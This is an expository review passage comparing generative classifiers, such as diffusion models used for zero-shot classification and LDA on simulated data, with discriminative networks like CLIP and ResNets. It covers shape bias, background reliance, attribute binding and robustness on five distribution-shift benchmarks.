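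The method is still slow. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* reports that classifying one photograph takes 18 seconds for cats and dogs and about 1,000 seconds for ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels. Using a small discriminative model to shortlist 20 labels reduced the ImageNet time to 150 seconds and raised accuracy from 61.4% to 62.6%. Clark and Jaini present their classifier as a way to study what image generators have learned, since it needs too much compute for practical use.

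The method also requires a model whose output depends on the caption. Imagen first generates a 64 × 64 pixel image, and two further models enlarge it. The first of these two reached only 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet, because the small image already provides most of the information and the caption adds little. The decoder in GBZ, the deep Bayes model, had a similar weakness because it never received the label.

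### Accuracy beside CLIP and ImageNet networks

The usual comparison is CLIP, a discriminative model trained to match images with captions. The table gives zero-shot accuracies from *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. OpenCLIP is a later, larger version of CLIP, and ObjectNet contains photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Dataset | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | CLIP (ResNet-50) | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) |
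|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 75.6% | 97.3% |
| Pet breeds | 87.3% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| Aircraft models | 26.4% | 19.3% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet | 61.4% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| ObjectNet | 43.4% | 40.0% | 69.2% |

Stable Diffusion beat the smallest CLIP on these datasets but was well behind OpenCLIP. Its training data may have limited its accuracy, because the filters that selected training images for size, visual appeal and decency would have rejected every CIFAR-10 test image and about 97% of ImageNet's.

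The researchers also trained a discriminative classifier on Stable Diffusion's internal features, using real labels. It reached 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.2% on ObjectNet, where comparing captions reached 43.4%. This suggests that a discriminative classifier can lose robustness that the generative model has, although the researchers took features from only one layer at one noise level.

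Clark and Jaini compared Imagen with the largest public version of the original CLIP on 13 datasets. Imagen did better on most of the low-resolution ones, scoring 84.3% against CLIP's 68.6% on CIFAR-100 and 62.7% against 21.5% on house numbers. On ImageNet the two were about equal when both received 64 × 64 images (62.7% for Imagen and 63.4% for CLIP), but CLIP reached 75.1% with larger images. Stable Diffusion got only 13.4% of house numbers right. It is also poor at drawing text, which Imagen does well.

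These comparisons mix differences in method with differences in training data. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* avoids this in a second experiment, using a diffusion model that was trained only on ImageNet and takes a class number instead of a caption. The next table compares it with discriminative networks trained on the same photographs. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that researchers chose because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

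| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9% | 11.9% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 20.8% | 39.9% |
| Diffusion classifier, 256 × 256 pixels | 77.5% | 20.0% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion classifier, 512 × 512 pixels | 79.1% | 30.2% | 33.9% |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier was 15 to 25 percentage points more accurate than its ordinary accuracy would predict. The researchers believed this was the first large gain in effective robustness without extra training data. But the classifier showed no such gain on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set. They note that ImageNet-A may favour the diffusion classifier because its images were chosen from those a discriminative network got wrong. Li and colleagues later ran a broader test with diffusion classifiers trained from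 scratch.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Discriminative networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture. The cue-conflict test measures this with altered photographs that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A model's shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have an average shape bias of 96%, according to *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023). Individual observers range from 92% to 99%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) notes that the human data come from ten people tested in a controlled laboratory.

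Jaini and colleagues tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. The first two are diffusion models. Parti instead converts an image into a sequence of tokens and predicts them one at a time, as a language model does with text, so it needs only one pass per label. The table includes their results on two other measures. "Distorted images" covers 17 datasets, including the cue-conflict images, sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy photographs. The last column shows whether a model makes mistakes on the same images as people do.

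| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images | Agreement with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one caption per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ViT-L | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
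| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

All three generative classifiers have a shape bias within the human range. The closest discriminative model, ViT-22B, has 22 billion parameters and was trained on four billion images.

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Clark and Jaini also report how often each model named the correct shape: 84.4% for Imagen, 72.5% for Stable Diffusion, 68.7% for ViT-22B and 51.6% for CLIP. Imagen's 99% shape bias means it almost never chose the texture, but it still got about one image in six wrong.

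A strong shape bias also does not guarantee accuracy on distorted images. ViT-L has less than half of Parti's shape bias but is 15 points more accurate. Giving CLIP 80 captions per label instead of one lowered its shape bias by 23 points and raised its accuracy by 16. The generative models used one caption per label, so it is fairer to compare their shape bias with CLIP's one-caption result of 80%.

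### Distorted images, shared mistakes and illusions

The human data for the 17 datasets come from 90 people and 85,120 trials. Jaini and colleagues describe Imagen and Stable Diffusion as close to human accuracy overall, but several discriminative models did better, including one version of ViT-22B that reached 84%. All three generative classifiers were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and the models also struggled to generate images of rotated or upside-down objects. Imagen did badly on images that kept only fine detail.

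The measure of agreement with human errors is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 70% of images. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of images (0.7² + 0.3²). Kappa is the share of the remaining 42% on which they also agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

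In this example, Imagen's kappa of 0.31 would mean agreement on about 71% of images. Imagen set a record, though people still agreed with each other substantially more. Stable Diffusion only matched CLIP with one caption, and Parti scored lower, so the result does not hold for generative classifiers in general.

On the cue-conflict images alone, the generative models made errors more like people's than the discriminative models did. But this test counts any answer other than the shape as an error, so some of the agreement probably reflects shape bias again. Jaini and colleagues connect their findings to those of Golan and colleagues, whose comparison with people on MNIST also favoured a generative model, ABS.

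The evidence on illusions is much more limited. Jaini and colleagues used four pictures, including a drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck and a rock that seems to have a face. They had Imagen, Stable Diffusion and a third generator, Muse, redraw each picture from a caption. With the caption "an image of a rabbit", the models drew a rabbit facing right, and with "an image of a duck", a duck facing left, which matches how people see the drawing. The models can therefore fit either interpretation to the drawing, but this does not show that they would find both without captions. The test also included no discriminative models for comparison.

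### What causes the shape bias

The generative classifiers differ from most of the discriminative networks in training data, size and use of captions, as well as in training objective. Diffusion models also train on noisy images, which could produce a shape bias by itself. Noise hides fine detail, including much of an object's texture, before it hides the object's outline.

Jaini and colleagues tested this by adding diffusion-style noise to the training images of a ResNet-50, an ordinary discriminative network. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. The 78% figure is the better comparison because a diffusion classifier adds noise to every image it classifies. Noise alone closed almost three-quarters of the gap between ResNet-50 and Imagen. But it also lowered the network's accuracy on distorted images from 56% to 43%, so it did not reproduce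 Imagen's overall performance.

Noise cannot explain Parti's 92%, since Parti does not learn by denoising. But Parti learned from a very large collection of captioned images, and other results suggest that such data matter. Jaini and colleagues tested two models trained to write captions for nine billion images. Both had a stronger shape bias than most discriminative models but a weaker one than the text-to-image models. The researchers suggest that generative modelling may help. However, a captioning model is closer to a discriminative classifier, because it predicts text from an image and never has to model the image itself. Its shape bias could equally come from the captions or the amount of data.

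*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varied the training objective more directly. It trained joint energy-based models like JEM with different weights on the generative part of the objective. As that weight increased, shape bias rose steadily to almost 70%, well above that of a ResNet-50. The researchers left out the purely generative model because it had not learned the categories.

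They also adjusted test images in small, noisy steps that made them more probable under the model. This strengthened the shape bias of models with a substantial generative part but hardly affected the purely discriminative one, so the generative objective seems to contribute to shape bias. But the best of these models was more than 20 points below Parti and Stable Diffusion, and noise, captions and data probably account for much of that gap.

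### Backgrounds and large objects

Backgrounds, like textures, can be shortcuts. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested reliance on backgrounds by changing them in photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder, so differences in how the models process captions should matter less.

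| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Regenerated from an automatic caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting backgrounds lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by 5 to 7. Removing the background lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 10 points and barely lowered OpenCLIP's. Stable Diffusion was more accurate with a background generated to suit the label than on the original photographs. Familiarity with computer-generated backgrounds cannot explain this gain, because backgrounds generated from an automatic caption lowered its accuracy.

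Fathi and colleagues attribute the problem to the scoring rule. A diffusion classifier adds up the denoising error over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object. ABS had the same difficulty with stripes and fog.

Large objects cause a similar error. In another test, the researchers showed the models scenes with two to five objects and two captions, one of which named a wrong object. Stable Diffusion chose the correct caption 95.3% of the time when the wrong name replaced the largest object's name, but only 58.5% of the time, not far above guessing, when it replaced a smaller object's name. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 76.8%. Word order in the captions also differed between the two conditions, but an analysis of the errors suggested that object size was the main cause. Clark and Jaini had noticed that Imagen often assigned the larger object's colour to the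 smaller one.

### Matching attributes to objects

A classifier can recognise everything in a scene and still mix up which attribute belongs to which object. Clark and Jaini tested this with computer-drawn scenes of two objects. A model had to choose, for example, between the captions "a yellow sphere and a gray cube" and "a gray sphere and a yellow cube". On this kind of task, Imagen scored 100%, Stable Diffusion 85% and CLIP 54%, where guessing would score 50%. Imagen's accuracy fell to between 66% and 73% when the captions described only one of the objects. When they described one object's size or position, all three models scored close to 50%.

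*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* found a smaller advantage on Winoground, a test with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order. Stable Diffusion scored 38.5%, OpenCLIP 33.0% and people 89.5%. Guessing would score 25%.

The advantage did not hold across a wider range of tests. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The diffusion classifiers did well on the positions of objects but poorly on counting, and CLIP models usually did better on the other tasks. Stable Diffusion 3 was the best of the three at drawing complex scenes, but it averaged 39%, compared with 43% for the earlier versions.

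Jeong and colleagues then tested the models on generated images. Each model classified its own images well, and better generators were also better at classifying their own images. But Stable Diffusion 3 scored 33 to 40 points lower on colour and position tasks when the images came from another version of Stable Diffusion. So a diffusion classifier can be sensitive to an image's style even when the objects and captions are of the same kind.

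Fathi and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion matched attributes to objects more accurately than OpenCLIP in five of seven categories. It was much less accurate on materials, at 7.9% against OpenCLIP's 25.9%. In photographs of two fruits with their natural colours, Stable Diffusion gave the first fruit the second one's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP.

### Noise levels and specialised images

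A diffusion classifier's accuracy also depends on how much noise is added to the image. The model can remove very light noise with any caption, while too much noise leaves hardly any of the image to compare. *Noise Matters* (2025) reports that averaging over five noise levels instead of using one raised Stable Diffusion's accuracy by about 23 points.

The best levels vary by model and task. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of each dataset to learn how to weight each level. This raised Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy from 63% to 98% on a test of matching attributes to objects, and from 30% to 42% on a test of spatial relations. The older versions gained little. Some of Stable Diffusion 3's failures therefore came from how the researchers had combined its errors across levels, but learning the weights required labelled examples, so the method was no longer zero-shot.

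Zero-shot classification works poorly on images unlike those in the training data. *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion on two-way classification and found that it was 48.8% accurate on chest X-rays and 39.7% on skin lesions. After further training on medical images, it reached 85.0% and 94.8%, compared with 91.6% and 93.6% for a ResNet-50. Each noisy copy of an image voted for a label, rather than having its error averaged with the others, because copies with heavy noise can dominate an average. Classifying each image took 3.72 seconds.

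Facial expressions gave a similar result. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, report zero-shot accuracy below 27%. They then trained the model further on labelled faces. Ordinary denoising training only lowers the error for the right caption, so they added a term that keeps the error higher for a wrong caption. This raised accuracy by 4.9 to 16.3 points on four datasets. As with the flow models on CIFAR-10, the generative classifier became more accurate when its training directly rewarded telling the classes apart. Dong and colleagues report that it was still more robust to noise and blur than discriminative classifiers.

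## Generative classifiers on five distribution-shift benchmarks

Text-to-image models train on far more pictures than most of the networks they are compared with, so tests of those models cannot isolate the effect of generative training. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same labelled data and compared them on five standard distribution-shift benchmarks. The generative classifiers were more accurate under shift on all five. This result is the main evidence that generative classifiers depend less on shortcuts, although part of the largest gain, on Waterbirds, seems to have other causes.

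### The datasets and their shortcuts

The benchmarks cover two kinds of shift, and FMoW combines both. In a subpopulation shift, the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions, and researchers report the lowest accuracy on any group. In a domain shift, the test data come from a new source, such as another hospital, and researchers report accuracy on that source.

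| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Test under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind the bird | Worst group |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, in photographs of celebrities | Gender, since very few of the blond people are men | Worst group |
| Camelyon | Tumour or not, in microscope images of lymph nodes | Traces of how a hospital stains and collects its samples | New hospital |
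| FMoW | 62 kinds of building and land use, in satellite images | Details that vary by region and year | Later years, worst region |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless, in online comments | Mentions of a religion, race, gender or LGBTQ people | Worst group |

Only Waterbirds has a deliberately added shortcut. Camelyon contains 455,954 image patches from 50 slides at five hospitals, according to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). Each patch is labelled by whether its central 32 × 32 pixels contain tumour tissue. Three of the hospitals supply the training images, and a network can learn cues from their staining that don't predict tumours at other hospitals.

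For CivilComments, *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. If many training comments that mention Muslims are toxic, a classifier can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity and mislabel harmless comments.

Waterbirds is by far the smallest of the five benchmarks, with 4,795 training images. FMoW has 76,863 training images and CivilComments has 269,038 comments, according to *Suitability Filter* (2025).

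### Training and selecting the models

The generative image classifiers were diffusion models, which pick the label with the smallest denoising error. Li and colleagues trained them with the default settings for image generation, which took about three days per dataset on one GPU. To classify an image from a two-class dataset, they tested each label on 100 noise samples, which took 200 passes through the network. To classify comments, they used the small language model described earlier, which starts each text with a class token.

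The discriminative image classifiers were ResNets in three sizes. For each, the researchers tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The discriminative text classifier was a Transformer that read the whole comment at once. Besides standard training, they tested three methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts:

- Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and uses it to find the examples that a second network should concentrate on.
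- Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the training examples with high loss, and trains a second network that sees those examples more often.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains a network on balanced data. It normally balances the combinations of label and shortcut, but here it could balance only the labels.

None of these methods received any information about the shortcuts. Li and colleagues also chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on ordinary validation data, weighting each class equally. Many studies instead use worst-group accuracy, which requires someone to identify the groups first. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that even methods with a reputation for not needing group labels, including Just Train Twice, often rely on them for tuning. In medicine, researchers may not discover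 which patients a model fails on until it is in use.

This makes the test realistic, but harder for methods that usually receive such help. On CelebA, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice had lower worst-group accuracy than standard training. Gourabathina and colleagues also found that some robustness methods did substantially worse than standard training on hospital data when they had no information about the groups.

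### Results under shift

The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data before the slash and accuracy under shift after it. The middle column shows whichever of the three shortcut-reducing methods did best under shift.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best shortcut-reducing method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 88.1% / 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 94.1% / 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
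| Camelyon | 95.2% / 78.3% | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 52.1% / 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 90.1% / 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

Under shift, the generative classifiers scored 8 to 47 percentage points higher than classifiers trained the standard way. Their lead over the best shortcut-reducing method was smaller on every dataset except Camelyon, though only slightly smaller on Waterbirds. On CelebA, DFR came within half a point of the generative classifier just by balancing blond and non-blond examples, and DFR's ordinary accuracy was about three points higher. The generative classifier's gain on CelebA may therefore come more from handling rare classes than from ignoring gender.

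The published figures have no error margins, and the generative image results for each dataset come from successive checkpoints of a single training run. A difference of half a point is therefore meaningless, but this uncertainty is very unlikely to explain the gaps on Waterbirds or Camelyon. If anything, the tuning favoured the discriminative networks, since the researchers did not tune the diffusion models.

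On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8.1 points of worst-group accuracy but lost 10.8 points of average accuracy, falling from 90.6% to 79.8%. A classifier can make a similar trade without learning better features, by calling more comments toxic. It then catches more of the toxic comments about a minority but mislabels many harmless ones. Average accuracy falls because most comments are harmless, and worst-group accuracy rises if the worst group consists of toxic comments. It is impossible to tell from the two accuracies alone how much of the gain came about this way.

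### Higher accuracy or effective robustness

A model can do better under shift simply because it is better at the task. To check for this, researchers plot each model's accuracy under shift against its ordinary accuracy. Discriminative models trained on the same dataset usually fall close to a line. A model above that line has effective robustness, meaning it does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

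By this measure, the generative classifiers showed effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW they were more accurate than the discriminative models on both kinds of data but lay on the same line.

On Waterbirds, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy of 79.4% is about what the discriminative trend predicts for a model with 96.8% ordinary accuracy, so the most striking result in the table is not an example of effective robustness. This prediction is an extrapolation, since none of the discriminative results in the table exceeds 90.8% on ordinary Waterbirds images. But it suggests that the generative classifier may have done well mainly because it learned more from a small dataset. It presumably still had to recognise the birds themselves to do as well as it did on the worst group.

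Li and colleagues also tested two datasets in which the training and test images show different varieties of the same broad classes. Generative classifiers showed effective robustness on both, with a larger margin on the dataset of 30 object classes than on the dataset of 17 animal classes. They compared these classifiers with published results for discriminative models, including some with adversarial training or stronger image augmentation. They describe generative classification as the first training approach to show effective robustness. The ImageNet-trained diffusion classifier had shown it earlier, though on only one of three shifted test sets.

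### Gradients that vanish and gradients that do not

Li and colleagues tested whether a discriminative classifier stops learning from examples it can already classify confidently using a shortcut. They measured how strongly each training example influenced the network's weights by the size of its loss gradient, using CivilComments with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group.

In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon fell almost to zero. The gradient from minority examples started high but also decayed, presumably because the network fitted them one by one. In the generative model, the gradients from the two groups stayed similar and grew slightly during training.

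The discriminative half of this result supports the explanation well. The generative half is weaker evidence. Training can always make a comment a little more probable, so a generative model's gradient for a single example never reaches zero. A persistent gradient shows that the model is still learning something, but it could be learning spelling or sentence structure, which have no bearing on toxicity. Fetaya and colleagues had found this problem in flows, where almost all of the training signal concerned details unrelated to the class.

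On CelebA, the diffusion model's accuracy rose during training as its denoising error on validation images fell, which suggests that it learned about the class as it improved. On Waterbirds, overfitting made both measures worse together. The quality of the generated images was a poorer guide to accuracy. The CelebA model already had about 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while its images still had obvious defects. A model can classify well despite such defects because the label depends only on the comparison between classes.

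### Adding p(x) to a discriminative classifier

Another possible explanation is that predicting text teaches a network useful features, however it then chooses the label. Much of modern language modelling relies on this effect. Li and colleagues tested the idea by moving the class token from the start of each comment to the end. The model then learns p(x) by predicting the words without access to the class, and p(y|x) by predicting the class from the whole comment.

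| What the model learns | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y given x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y given x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x given y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning p(x) as well made no real difference. The benefit appeared only when the model predicted the words from the class and used those predictions to choose the label. This is the paper's best-controlled comparison because all three models have the same architecture and number of parameters.

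It also shows how much architecture affects accuracy. The discriminative model here had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, while the one in the main results, which reads the whole comment at once, reached 53.3%. This 17.6-point difference is more than twice the generative classifier's 8.1-point lead over the stronger discriminative model. With matched designs, the generative classifier leads by 25.7 points.

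### Two linear classifiers on simulated data

To study the difference more closely, Li and colleagues turned to simulated data with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature equals y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut feature equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the other 10%, where B sets its scale.
- The remaining features, usually about 1,000 of them, are random noise unrelated to the class.

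Examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong class form the minority group.

The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class. The two Gaussians have different means, μ₊ and μ₋, but share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together within a class. Bayes' rule then reduces to a weighted sum of the features, and the classifier chooses +1 if the sum is positive. The weights are

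w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The discriminative classifier is logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum but learns the weights directly from the labels.

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone can classify the data almost perfectly. LDA and logistic regression had similar ordinary accuracy, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority group. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression gave the shortcut substantial weight until it had thousands of examples.

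### The large-sample case

With unlimited data, one can calculate the LDA weights by hand. The features are independent within each class, so each feature's weight is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class.

For the core feature, the means are +1 and −1 and the variance is σ², so the weight is 2/σ². For the shortcut, the mean in class +1 is 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B, so the class means differ by 1.6B. Its variance is B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B². The shortcut's weight is therefore

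1.6B / 0.36B² = 4.44 / B

The shortcut's value is always B or −B, so multiplying it by this weight adds or subtracts 4.44, whatever B is.

When B = 1 and σ = 0.15, LDA's weights are about 89 for the core feature and 4.4 for the shortcut. For a minority example from class +1, the weighted sum is 89 × core − 4.4. LDA misclassifies the example only if the core feature is less than 0.05, more than six standard deviations below its mean of 1, which almost never happens.

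At σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to about 5.6 while the shortcut's stays at 4.4. LDA now classifies a minority example correctly only if its core feature exceeds 0.8, which is just a third of a standard deviation below the mean, so it gets about 63% of the minority group right.

| Core standard deviation | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Minority accuracy, LDA | Minority accuracy, ideal classifier |
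|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 88.9 | 4.4 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 63% | 84% |

The last column uses the correct weight for the shortcut, which is 2.2. This is the natural logarithm of 9, because a cue that is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1. LDA gives the shortcut a weight of 4.4, twice the correct value, because it treats a feature with only two possible values as if it followed a bell curve. Logistic regression does not make this assumption and approaches the ideal classifier as the amount of data grows. At σ = 0.6, the ideal classifier is also more accurate overall than LDA (97.5% vs. 96.2%).

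LDA also performed worse than logistic regression in the earlier simulations at σ = 0.6. Li and colleagues suggest that a generative classifier relies more on features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them. The calculation also points to the generative model's incorrect assumptions about the shortcut as a second cause. Naive Bayes overcounted a duplicated background cue for a similar reason. Diffusion models make far weaker assumptions than LDA, so it is hard to predict how much of this error would carry over to them.

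### Why scale matters to the discriminative classifier

If a weighted sum can separate the training classes perfectly, ordinary training pushes logistic regression towards the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that still puts every training example's weighted sum on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it.

Under that rule, the shortcut needs a weight of c/B to contribute c to the sum, and that weight adds c²/B² to the sum of squares. Doubling B therefore cuts the added term to a quarter for the same contribution. In LDA, doubling B doubles the difference between the means but quadruples the variance, so the weight halves and the contribution stays the same.

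Minority examples should discourage the classifier from using the shortcut, because the shortcut pushes them towards the wrong class. But with few examples and about 1,000 noise features, each example's noise is nearly unique, so the classifier can use it to memorise the minority examples.

A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose there are 100 training examples, ten of them in the minority, and 1,024 noise features with the variance of 0.36 that Li and colleagues used. If one treats the fingerprints as not overlapping and ignores the variation in the core feature, the maximum-margin solution works out as follows:

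| Shortcut scale B | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The classifier gets the rest of the required margin by memorising noise. The core feature narrowly outweighs the shortcut at B = 1, but the shortcut outweighs it at B = 2, so the classifier then gets most new minority examples wrong despite labelling every one in the training set correctly. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network likewise had perfect training accuracy but poor worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

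### Phase diagrams

Li and colleagues then varied the shortcut's scale and the amount of noise together, using only 32 training examples, and recorded which method performed better on ordinary and shifted data. They call the resulting maps generalization phase diagrams, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

LDA usually does better than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data when the noise features vary a lot, because logistic regression overfits to them. When they vary little, logistic regression does better on both. At some intermediate levels, logistic regression does better on ordinary data because it uses the shortcut, while LDA does better under shift. LDA almost never does better on ordinary data but worse under shift. As the core feature becomes less precise, LDA relies more on the shortcut and the noise.

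The researchers place the real datasets on these diagrams. Waterbirds and FMoW fall in the region where the generative classifier does better on both kinds of data, CelebA and CivilComments in the region where each classifier does better on one, and Camelyon on the border between the two regions. But the researchers placed the datasets using results they already had, so the diagrams describe those results and did not predict them. The researchers acknowledge that the scale of a shortcut and the amount of noise are hard to measure in real images or text. Someone with a new dataset therefore cannot use the diagrams to decide which kind of classifier to train.

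### Comparison with pretrained networks

Few people would train a classifier from scratch on a dataset as small as Waterbirds. Most work on these benchmarks starts with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, or with BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Pretrained networks usually do much better on Waterbirds than the discriminative ones in this study.

| Discriminative classifier on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
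|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, from scratch | 32.2% |
| ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, standard training | 70.8% |
| Logistic regression on DINOv2 features, smallest model | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression on DINOv2 features, largest model | 92.8% |

The second row comes from *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). The last two rows come from *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) and use features from DINOv2, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. None of these classifiers was given information about which birds were on the wrong background. A simple discriminative classifier using features from the largest DINOv2 model beat the generative classifier's 79.4% by 13 points.

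The network trained from scratch seems to have learned to recognise neither the birds nor the backgrounds well. It scored 88.8% on ordinary images, whereas a classifier that recognised every background would label 95% of the training images correctly. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), standard training reached 74.9% on the worst group, but only 33.4% when the training set contained no birds on the wrong background. The network trained from scratch did about as badly as the 33.4% result, even though its training set included such birds.

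But pretraining does not reliably solve the problem. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer of several networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, and tested them on Waterbirds and CelebA. With standard training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% across networks and settings. In tests by Rammohan and colleagues, OpenCLIP scored 46.9% on Waterbirds without further training.

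On CelebA, Li and colleagues compared the generative classifier with a fine-tuned ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 improved on the networks trained from scratch but still lacked the generative classifier's effective robustness. Li and colleagues call the comparison unfair to the generative model because the ResNet-50's pretraining used 1.2 million extra labelled images.

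The objection is weaker for CivilComments. *UNMASK* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies under standard training of 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. The generative classifier reached 61.4% without pretraining, though *UNMASK* also reports about 72% for versions of DFR that use known shortcuts to balance the data.

Among the five benchmarks, the objection that the baseline is weak applies least to Camelyon, where training from scratch is common practice. A discriminative network trained from scratch in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* was 96.6% accurate at the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at two new ones. The 78.3% that Li and colleagues report for standard training is therefore not unusually low, and the generative classifier's 90.8% is a large improvement.

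Recent work on FMoW, such as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), starts from CLIP. CLIP does poorly on these satellite images without further training but improves substantially with it.

Li and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch to compare what the two objectives learn from the same examples. A pretrained network also draws on knowledge of birds or language from other data, so these figures don't address that comparison. The study supports the claim that generative training learns better from the same examples. It does not show that someone with a good pretrained network should switch to a generative classifier, and Li and colleagues did not test a generative classifier pretrained at this scale.

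### Size, architecture and a pretrained encoder

The diffusion models are also larger than the discriminative image classifiers, with 395 million parameters against 26 million for a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues tested whether larger discriminative networks would close the performance gap. On Waterbirds and Camelyon, moving from ResNet-50 up to ResNet-152 brought no improvement. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 brought no further improvement. On the comments benchmark, the discriminative model in the main results was larger than the generative one, with 67 million parameters against 42 million.

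Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon, a small diffusion model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size, which suggests that the larger one overfitted.

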